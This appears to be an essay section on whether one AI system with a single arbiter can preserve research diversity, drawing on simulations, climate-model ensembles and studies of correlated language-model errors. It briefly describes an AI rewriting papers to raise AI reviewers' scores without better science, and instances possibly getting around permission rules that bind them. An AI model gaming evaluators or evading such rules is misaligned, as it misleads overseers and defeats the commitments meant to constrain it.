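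An arbiter's preferences can also change what people send it. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, asked a language model to rewrite papers after giving it their AI reviews. The rewrites raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points without improving the science, and made the papers 6.5% more similar to one another.

Inside a single system, this could happen without any attempt to game the scores. An instance with the same weights as the arbiter can predict the arbiter's verdict fairly well, and may drop an idea it expects to be rejected before proposing it. The arbiter would then reject few proposals, and nobody could tell from its records that ideas were missing.

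### More than one standard

Evaluators can also differ because they want different things. In 1843 the chemist Justus von Liebig proposed a model of photosynthesis because he wanted to improve crops. In 1870 Adolf Baeyer proposed another to explain the role of formaldehyde. Later researchers with other aims took parts from existing models and adapted them.

In *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?*, Michelini and Osorio (2025) use this history to motivate a simulation on an NK landscape, where an approach is a string of yes-or-no choices. The simulated scientists may score the same approach differently, and a number d sets the probability that they disagree about the value of any one element. Each scientist changes one choice at a time, keeps changes that improve her own score, and adopts other scientists' approaches if she prefers them.

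In communities of 30, scientists with different standards did best when they all shared every approach they had tried, including those they had rejected. An approach worthless to one scientist was sometimes valuable to another, which Michelini and Osorio call proxy serendipity. With open sharing and d above about 0.3, these communities beat communities with one standard, though they took longer. When scientists shared only their favourite approaches, and only with two neighbours, much of the useful information never reached the people who would have valued it.

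A single system could meet the condition of open sharing more easily than human scientists, who get little credit for reporting failures. Its instances can post everything they try.

The simulation measures success by each scientist's own standards. When Michelini and Osorio instead chose one scientist's standard at random and scored everybody by it, diverse communities never did better than uniform ones. This doesn't show that plural standards are useless to a system with one arbiter, because the score is an average over all the scientists, many of whom were pursuing aims that the chosen standard doesn't reward. An arbiter needs only the best approach that anybody has found. Diverse communities explored more approaches in total, so they might have found a better one, but the average doesn't measure that.

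Plural standards may also achieve little if everyone takes advice from the same source. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O’Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 scientists searching an NK landscape with 20 choices, where they could consult an AI adviser. The adviser took one of the community's ten best approaches and suggested copying four of its choices. Scientists followed the advice only if it improved their results.

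Communities with this adviser did well at first, then settled on a poor solution. Their approaches converged faster than those of communities without AI, so they lost transient diversity. In a second version, scientists consulted the AI instead of experimenting, and it always suggested part of the single best approach. These communities did worst at every setting, partly because scientists kept using their turns to get suggestions that no longer helped.

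O'Brien and colleagues also tried an adviser that tested all 16 combinations of the four choices and recommended the best one for each scientist. This worked well when scientists consulted it occasionally. When they consulted it often, the community again settled too early, and communities in which only half the scientists had access did better. The adviser could not stop anybody's work, so an arbiter could reduce diversity just by giving every instance its recommendations. A system could prevent this by withholding the arbiter's advice from some instances.

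### Can an arbiter bind itself?

An unpopular line of research may fail many times before it succeeds. A promise to fund it means little if the arbiter can withdraw the money after the first bad result. So it matters whether an agent can bind itself to keep funding research it believes is failing, and whether it ever should.

An arbiter with accurate beliefs has no reason to bind itself, because its best policy is to calculate how many failures would make a hypothesis not worth pursuing and stop after that many. Binding itself helps when it is wrong about its own methods.

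Suppose a hypothesis has a 15% chance of being true, each experiment costs 1 unit, and confirming the hypothesis is worth 200 units. A false hypothesis never passes the experiment. If the arbiter thinks the experiment would detect a true hypothesis 90% of the time, it will give up after two failures, when it puts the hypothesis's probability at about 0.2%. But if the experiment actually detects a true hypothesis only 10% of the time, as might happen with an unsuitable stain, it is worth continuing until the twelfth failure. At that detection rate, two experiments would find a true hypothesis 19% of the time, and twelve would find it 72% of the time.

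A binding promise to run up to twelve experiments would protect the system from the arbiter's misplaced confidence. But if the confidence was justified, nearly all of the last ten experiments would be wasted. A general rule against early cancellation makes sense if the arbiter knows from experience that a few of its confident rejections are mistaken but doesn't know which ones to correct.

Qian and Xu, in *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies*, describe the opposite failure, in which a centralised economy can't commit itself to stopping bad projects. If a project has already used 10 units of money and would return 7 if given another 5, finishing it loses 8 in total and stopping loses 10. The funder therefore finishes a project that was never worth starting. This protects projects that have already absorbed a lot of money more than it protects unpopular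 hypotheses, and in the 1970s those projects would have been research on acid.

#### Fixed budgets

A developer could reserve 5% of the system's computing power for hypotheses that the arbiter considers unlikely. This would protect the total but not any particular project, so the arbiter could still move the computing power between projects every week and never let one reach its twelfth experiment. Guaranteeing each project enough computing power for a set number of experiments would be better. The arbiter would still choose the projects, though, and might pick the unlikely hypotheses closest to its own opinion.

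#### Lotteries

Choosing projects at random removes that influence. *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour* describes a simulation in which a central body chooses among proposed projects on a landscape where height represents a project's importance. Choosing by past record did slightly better than choosing at random on small landscapes, but much worse on large ones. Avin likewise found, in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, that funding with a random element beat peer review on large landscapes. Presumably reviewers keep returning to areas that have already done well, which leaves most of a large field unexplored.

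*Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin, 2018) reports that the Health Research Council of New Zealand and the Volkswagen Foundation use a lottery to help choose grants meant to encourage novel ideas. *Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding* reports that Avin's simulations favour combining a lottery with peer review, because review suits established topics while chance can reach undiscovered ones.

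If a single system is wrongly certain that a hypothesis is false, an unweighted lottery still gives that hypothesis the same chance as any other entry, whereas the seeds that Dimakopoulou and Van Roy gave their agents would give it none. But somebody has to enter the hypothesis, and the draw decides only which projects begin. Unless winning guarantees a project a set number of experiments, the arbiter can cancel it as easily as any other.

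#### Sealed teams

The system could also give a team its resources and hide its results from the arbiter until an agreed date. In the twelve-experiment example, an arbiter that hasn't seen the first two failures has no new reason to stop the experiments. But until that date, other instances can't learn from the team's work and may repeat its mistakes. The team itself would lose less if the seal were one-way, because it could read about everybody else's failures without reporting its own.

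#### Who can break the promise?

These devices all depend on the arbiter being unable to revoke them. If it controls the computers, it can cancel the budget, repeat the draw or break the seal. It would be most inclined to do so when it was most confident that a line of inquiry was hopeless, which is also when the restraint matters most if it is mistaken.

The developer could instead write the promise into a fixed rule that no instance has permission to change. The system would still be one superintelligence, because its ultimate decision procedure can be a rule. The rule would bind the instances as long as they couldn't get around their permissions. But the developer could still change it, and might well do so if the system reported that 5% of its computing power was going to waste.

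For the promise to bind the developer too, someone else would have to control the resources, such as an independent trust with its own computers. That would be a real commitment, but the trust would be a second arbiter. So a single decision-maker can make it difficult or slow to abandon an unpopular line of research, but can't make it impossible while remaining the only decision-maker. That may be enough in practice, since human funders rarely promise more.

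### What one arbiter does better

A community must eventually stop disagreeing for its discoveries to be useful. In the models that Smaldino and colleagues reviewed, distrustful camps sometimes never did. An arbiter can declare a question settled and move every instance to the better theory the same day. Singer and Garzino Demo worry about cautious managers who suppress wild ideas, but a manager can also end a dispute that has stopped producing anything new.

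A single arbiter also avoids duplication. If ten laboratories independently choose among ten promising approaches at random, they will cover only six or seven on average. An arbiter can assign one laboratory to each approach. Some duplication is useful as replication, but an arbiter can order that too, for the results that most need it.

External tests make an arbiter's biases matter less. When Wen and colleagues scored their automated researchers by measured performance, some methods they had expected to fail turned out to work. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof that the arbiter finds implausible. If the system can test every proposal, it hardly matters which ones the arbiter prefers.

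But the arbiter usually chooses the tests, and they can be bad. Palmer's study was an external test of the bacterial theory, and it gave the wrong result because of the stain.

A good test rejects nearly all the bad projects it receives, but it can't recover a good project that nobody sent to it. Suppose a test passes 95% of good projects and 1% of bad ones. If one evaluator from the earlier example decides which projects to test, the system accepts 66.5% of the good projects and 0.3% of the bad ones. If any of three independent evaluators can send a project for testing, the system accepts 92.4% of the good ones and 0.7% of the bad ones. A developer could therefore keep one strict arbiter for accepting conclusions and let any of several differently trained evaluators approve a first experiment.

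## Whether separate developers are more diverse

The sceptical case against a single system depends on how much separate developers' systems really differ. A single system's copies, variants and internal critics may share many errors, but if separate developers' systems shared nearly as many, the single system would lose little by relying on its own.

### Climate models from one institute and from many

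Climate scientists have built two kinds of model ensemble and compared them with the real world. A climate model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how heat, air and water move through it. Clouds are too small for the grid, so modellers approximate them with formulas whose settings are uncertain. One kind of ensemble runs a single institute's model many times with different settings. The other collects models from institutes around the world. These models differ in their formulas and numerical methods as well as their settings.

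In a good ensemble of climate models, the real climate should look like just another member. To test this, climate scientists rank the observed value at each place, such as the average rainfall, among the models' values. With nine models, there are ten possible ranks. If the ensemble is good, each rank comes up about equally often, and a bar chart of the ranks, called a rank histogram, is flat. If the models are too alike, the observed value often lies above or below all of theirs, and the chart is U-shaped. If they differ too much, the observed value is usually near the middle, and the chart is dome-shaped.

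For two generations of models from the 2000s and early 2010s, the ensembles that combined models from many institutes had slightly domed charts that didn't differ significantly from flat ones. Five of six ensembles built by single institutes had U-shaped charts that did differ significantly from flat ones, though one of the five did so only narrowly.

The failures depended on what the modellers had chosen to vary. An earlier test checked four of the single-model ensembles on nine features of the climate. Three of the four gave a realistic range for both temperature and rainfall. But all four failed on air pressure at sea level and on reflected sunlight under clear skies, probably because the modellers had mainly varied settings that affect clouds. The two ensembles with 31 varied settings failed on two and three features, while those with 13 and 15 failed on six and eight. Engineered diversity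 in general has this limitation, since it covers only the uncertainties that the designer thought of varying.

Climate scientists also count the independent ways in which an ensemble's members differ, called its effective degrees of freedom. They break the differences between members into separate geographical patterns and calculate the share of the total variation that each pattern explains. If the shares are f₁, f₂ and so on,

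effective degrees of freedom = 1 / (f₁² + f₂² + …).

Four equally important patterns of variation score 4, while one pattern with 90% of the variation and another with 10% score only 1.2. Ensembles from many institutes generally scored higher than those from one, and the scores of some single-model ensembles soon levelled off as members were added. One single-model ensemble scored about as high as those from many institutes but still failed the rank test, so its members differed in many ways without covering the real climate.

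The only single-institute ensemble to pass the rank test was made of versions that differed in structure. A Japanese group took two generations of its own model and swapped three components between them, including the treatment of clouds, to make eight versions. One owner can therefore get some of the benefit of separate developers by changing a model's structure as well as its settings. But the test is easier to pass with only eight members, and on another measure the eight versions still tended to be closer to each other than to the real climate.

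The institutes are not fully independent either. They share code and ideas, and some of the international ensemble's members are the same model at different resolutions. Errors in different institutes' models tend to be correlated, and the ensemble's average doesn't keep getting closer to the observations as more models are added. Models of both kinds simulated too much rain over parts of the central Pacific, North America and northern Asia. Modellers had also adjusted their models to match past observations, so passing a test on the recent climate doesn't guarantee a good range of forecasts.

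Still, the climate results support the sceptics. Models from separate institutes differed in ways that one institute mostly failed to produce by varying its own model. It is unclear whether AI developers differ from one another as much as climate institutes do.

### The same wrong answers from different companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards to measure how often language models make the same mistake. The first had 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the second, which covered 349 open models and mostly had ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

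Having the same developer made little difference to how often two models made the same errors. After controlling for accuracy and some other features, models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on the first leaderboard, and 7 points more often on the second. Accuracy mattered more. On the first leaderboard, the estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies would share about 60% of their wrong answers, while two that were each one standard deviation more accurate would share about 74%.

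One pair of models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An undisclosed common origin could explain the match. If so, counting companies would overstate the number of separate developers.

The comparison with random choice exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose 60% of people who miss a question choose one wrong option, 30% another and 10% the last. Two people who made their mistakes independently would still pick the same wrong answer 46% of the time. The study had no human comparison for these questions. Better models may also agree more because they miss only the hardest questions, which may have especially tempting wrong answers.

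The small effect of company comes from comparing different models from one company with models from different companies. The comparison doesn't include copies of the same model. It suggests that an owner with several distinct models would have only slightly less diversity than several owners with one model each. An owner with a million copies of one model could have much less.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) gives some idea of how closely copies of a model agree. It sampled GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, 50 times on each of a set of graduate-level science questions. In 77% of cases, at least 40 of the 50 samples gave the same answer, and in almost half of those cases that answer was wrong. In a smaller exploratory test, GPT models and two of three Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. The errors of different companies' models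 thus overlap, though probably less than the errors of copies do.

### Three forecasters or one?

Forecasting is closer to research than a multiple-choice test is, because nobody knows the answer in advance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error on each question was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Some of the models had probably seen some outcomes in training, but leaving out the questions where this seemed likely barely changed the result.

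Three models with an error correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 1.2 independent models by the formula for the effective number, though Spiro puts the figure at about 1.3. Spiro cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to 2.1 independent people.

However, part of the models' correlation comes from the events rather than the models. Suppose each event is a coin toss, and two forecasters estimate its probability with unrelated errors of about 10 percentage points. Both forecasts will be about 50 points too low if the coin lands heads and about 50 points too high if it lands tails. The shared result contributes a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's own error only 0.01, so the measured correlation is 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, even though the forecasters' own errors are unrelated. The events on Metaculus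 were less uncertain than coin tosses, but the same effect must have raised the 0.77. The range for people came from other research, so the comparison isn't matched.

The models' average bias is better evidence of a common cause, since luck in the outcomes should mostly cancel out over hundreds of questions. All three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. The bias was largest on technology, at about 25 points. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the human forecasts on Metaculus had almost exactly the same bias on technology, and across five topics the human and AI biases correlated at 0.87. Five topics are too few to rule out coincidence, but we would expect this pattern if three companies had trained their models on writing by people who shared these expectations.

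Human forecasters, a more independent group, did better on the same questions. Their combined forecast had an average squared error of 0.084, about half the best model's 0.161. These were 2024-era models that had to answer with a single number and no explanation, so the gap is weak evidence about what current systems can do.

### Which differences go with different mistakes

The way models write may be a better guide to whether they will make different mistakes than which company made them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended requests and used a file-compression program to measure how much the responses had in common.

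A compression program shrinks a text by exploiting its repeated patterns. If two texts share patterns, the program can compress them better together than separately. Writing C for the compressed size, the distance between texts x and y is

(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

Suppose the two texts compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately. If they compress to 1,900 bytes together, the distance is 0.75. If they share so many patterns that they compress to 1,300 bytes together, the distance is 0.25. Two texts may also compress well together because they use the same characters equally often. Tieman and Markou therefore scrambled the order of the characters, measured the distances again and removed the part of the original distances that the scrambled ones could explain.

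They then gave the models ten sets of questions with known answers and calculated how often each pair gave the same wrong answer. To avoid the problem with the leaderboard comparison, they estimated how tempting each wrong answer was from the behaviour of the other 36 models. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.167 and the pairs that wrote most differently scored 0.086. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference, with the pairs at the two extremes scoring 0.141 and 0.139. The embeddings at the centre of the "Artificial Hivemind" dispute may therefore be a poor guide to whether models share mistakes.

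Models that differ more tend to make different mistakes, but even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would explain. The measure only weakly predicts which pairs will fail together. After controlling for ability and meaning, its rank correlation with shared failure averaged −0.22. The correlation was stronger on two of the hardest tests, reaching −0.45 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The correction for tempting answers also discounts any mistake that attracts all 38 models, the kind a community of developers would find hardest to notice.

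The measure requires only a model's outputs, so one owner could use it to choose which of its variants to keep. Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether doing so improves a group's results. An owner that trained its variants to score well might teach them only to write differently.

### Learning from one another's output

Differences between models may matter more over time, as models train on text that other models wrote. A model trained repeatedly on its own output tends to lose rare information and repeat its errors, a process called model collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tests whether a group of models resists collapse better than a single model.

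The researchers made 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text equally among them. After training, each copy wrote new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled this text, divided it among the copies again and repeated the process for ten rounds. They scored each group by its average perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among for the next piece of text, so lower is better.

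A single model trained on everything did best at first, but groups did better when results were averaged over more than two or three rounds. Over all ten rounds, the group of four did best. When Hodel and West used a model almost three times as large, the best group size over ten rounds rose to 16. Replacing a tenth of the artificial text with real text improved the results but hardly changed the best group size. They argue that groups do better because a model learns little from text like its own, while text from a model with different training can restore something it has lost.

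This supports having several models, but not necessarily several developers. All the models in a group started as copies of one base model, and a single owner could divide its data in the same way. The models were also thousands of times smaller than current ones, and the test measured how well they preserved existing knowledge, whereas research has to add to it. The strongest lesson for a single owner may be to compare arrangements over more than one round. An owner that compared one large model with several specialised ones after a single round would have chosen the arrangement that later did worst.

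### Two refutations in one month

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, found by an internal model. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition specifies values for three variables and is met if at least one of them has its specified value. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps, so each extra variable doubles the work.

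According to the hypothesis, the worst-case time is exponential, growing at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c greater than zero, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. OpenAI's algorithm takes time that grows roughly like e^(n/√log n), according to Aaronson (2026). Since √log n keeps growing, n/√log n is an ever smaller fraction of n, so the time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every fixed c greater than zero.

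Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI announced its own result on 26 October, so Claude can't have worked from the announcement. Самойлова's Russian news report *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (2026) describes the two results as independent.

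#### Was it the same algorithm?

Both algorithms are deterministic, meaning that they make no random choices. Both also count all the solutions, although refuting the hypothesis requires only finding out whether there is one. Anthropic describes OpenAI's result as similar to its own. Counting suggests related methods, because many algebraic techniques count solutions as a by-product. But two quite different algebraic algorithms could both do this, so it is unclear whether the models had the same central insight.

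#### Did one result confirm the other?

The second company's proof added little to the credibility of the first, because both were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A second result adds more when no such check is possible, as when two laboratories separately find bacteria in ulcer patients. With a Lean proof, people still need to check whether the statement in Lean means what it should. Szeider did this for OpenAI's proof in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it correctly states the intended result, with a somewhat weaker limit on the running time.

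Nobody could have confirmed the result by running the algorithm. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's fastest version tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables or conditions, far more than any computer could store. Agreement between developers will be more valuable in sciences that have no equivalent of Lean, but errors the developers share will also be harder to detect there.

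#### Was the problem ripe?

Two models might also solve a problem at about the same time because the necessary ideas were already in the literature and both models had become good enough to combine them. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. This suggests the result was within reach of existing methods, although those researchers had the advantage of knowing a proof existed.

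A similar coincidence in quantum cryptography involved only one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, of two University of California campuses, used it to solve the same open problem as Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT who also used it. They submitted their papers three hours apart, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*. Ananth and Sahai used a system that helps models propose and criticise solutions, while Ragavan directed the model in two-hour stretches. Neither side knew about the other, but both had heard about the problem at the same talk earlier that month, according to UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*.

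Simultaneous discovery can happen with one model or two, so it doesn't by itself show how alike two developers' models are. We also hear about problems that two models solved far more often than about problems that neither could solve. The 3-SAT case shows that both companies' models could reach the result, so it isn't an example of a discovery that needed a second developer, although the world would still have had the result if either company had never tried.

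### How developers influence one another

Projects at separate companies can also be linked before either publishes anything. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, by proving that the equations for three-dimensional fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI began the effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). It used about 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars.

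Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had already worked on the problem for almost a year. Willison reports that they had a breakthrough on 15 August and used both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Scientific American (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied using the pair's prompts or proofs. But even a rumour that somebody has solved a problem helps a rival decide where to use its computing power.

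News of success spreads much faster through a rumour like this than news of failure. In Hu and colleagues' search experiments, sharing dead ends seemed safer than sharing favourites. But rival companies tend to keep their failures secret, so others repeat them, while their successes leak out and draw everyone to the same problem.

### Why their models become alike

Rumours affect what developers work on, but developers' models are also alike in less obvious ways. Spiro suggests three possible causes: training on the same internet text, similar training on people's preferences, and the same basic architecture, the transformer. The forecasting experiment couldn't separate their effects.

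*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) provides some evidence about the role of training. Parikh asked 105 models from more than twenty developers for one-word answers, such as the name of a tree. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to the tree question. Asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. The census counts exact words, so the doubts about embeddings don't apply to it.

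The models weren't simply repeating the most common words in their training data. Among the answers given, the most popular was also the most common word in only 14 of 96 categories, and "serendipity" is rare in ordinary writing. Parikh also tested versions of three families of open models from different stages of training. The models moved most towards the popular answers when developers trained them on examples of instructions and good responses. This fits Fortier and colleagues' view that later training brings out preferences already present in the base model. If so, different developers' models become alike both because they start from similar text and because developers select similar behaviour from what the models learned.

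Shared tests probably also make separate developers' models more alike. If two companies each try a hundred changes to their training and keep the ones that raise the same public scores, they will tend to keep similar changes. Neither has much reason to keep a change that helps only with untested questions. Researchers also publish their methods and move between companies; several of Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Text written by one company's models ends up on the internet, where other companies collect it for training.

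Competition strengthens most of these pressures, because a company that has fallen behind can catch up fastest by copying what works. Separate developers still produce some diversity without anyone planning it. A single owner would have no rival to copy and could deliberately train its models in different ways, just as Littlewood and Miller's programming teams were assigned different methods, which can in theory work better than only keeping the teams apart. But the owner would have to keep choosing to do this, and without rivals it might see little reason to pay for models that would probably be worse at most tasks than one trained with the best-known method.

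### What separation still provides

Even when evaluators' judgments are highly correlated, one can accept a good idea that others reject if each can act alone. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that use language models to choose job applicants, with each firm interviewing the top quarter. If all the firms used one model that ranked applicants the same way, 75% of applicants would get no interview. When each of 20 firms picked a model at random, about 20% got none. Independent rankings would have left out only 0.3%, so correlated rankings excluded many more applicants. But the 20 firms still gave applicants about the same chance of at least one interview as five or six independent firms would have. Some firms must have picked the same model, so 20 different models might have done better.

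A hypothesis that needs a first experiment is in much the same position as these applicants. One owner could run 20 evaluators and let any of them approve an experiment, as a system with plural arbiters would, but the owner could later overrule all 20 with one decision. If 20 companies each owned one of the evaluators, stopping every project would take 20 decisions. This protection would remain even if the companies' models were identical, because it depends on who controls the computers. It would be weaker if all the companies depended on the same investors or suppliers.

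Secrecy also helps keep different approaches going. Companies that can't read each other's results are like distant scientists in Zollman's ring, so an unlucky result at one doesn't discourage the others. But secrecy wastes effort, as when OpenAI spent millions of dollars on a problem that Buckmaster and Alpöge had already worked on for most of a year. A single system could get the same benefit with less waste by using teams that can't see each other's results, if its arbiter didn't look at those results too early.

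Differences in aim may add more diversity than differences in ownership. Parikh scored each model by how surprising its answers were given those of all the other models, in bits. Each extra bit means that the answers were half as likely on average. Models from the leading American developers averaged 1.54 bits and those from Chinese developers 1.59, so the two groups were almost equally conventional. Models that developers or hobbyists had tuned to take on a persona averaged 2.50. Much of this extra variety disappeared when the models gave only their most likely answer, and choosing an unusual tree is different from making a scientific discovery. Still, the leading developers all sell general-purpose assistants to similar customers, which gives them similar reasons to prefer conventional answers. A laboratory that wanted only to cure one disease, or to test theories that the others had abandoned,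 might add more diversity than another company building the same kind of assistant.
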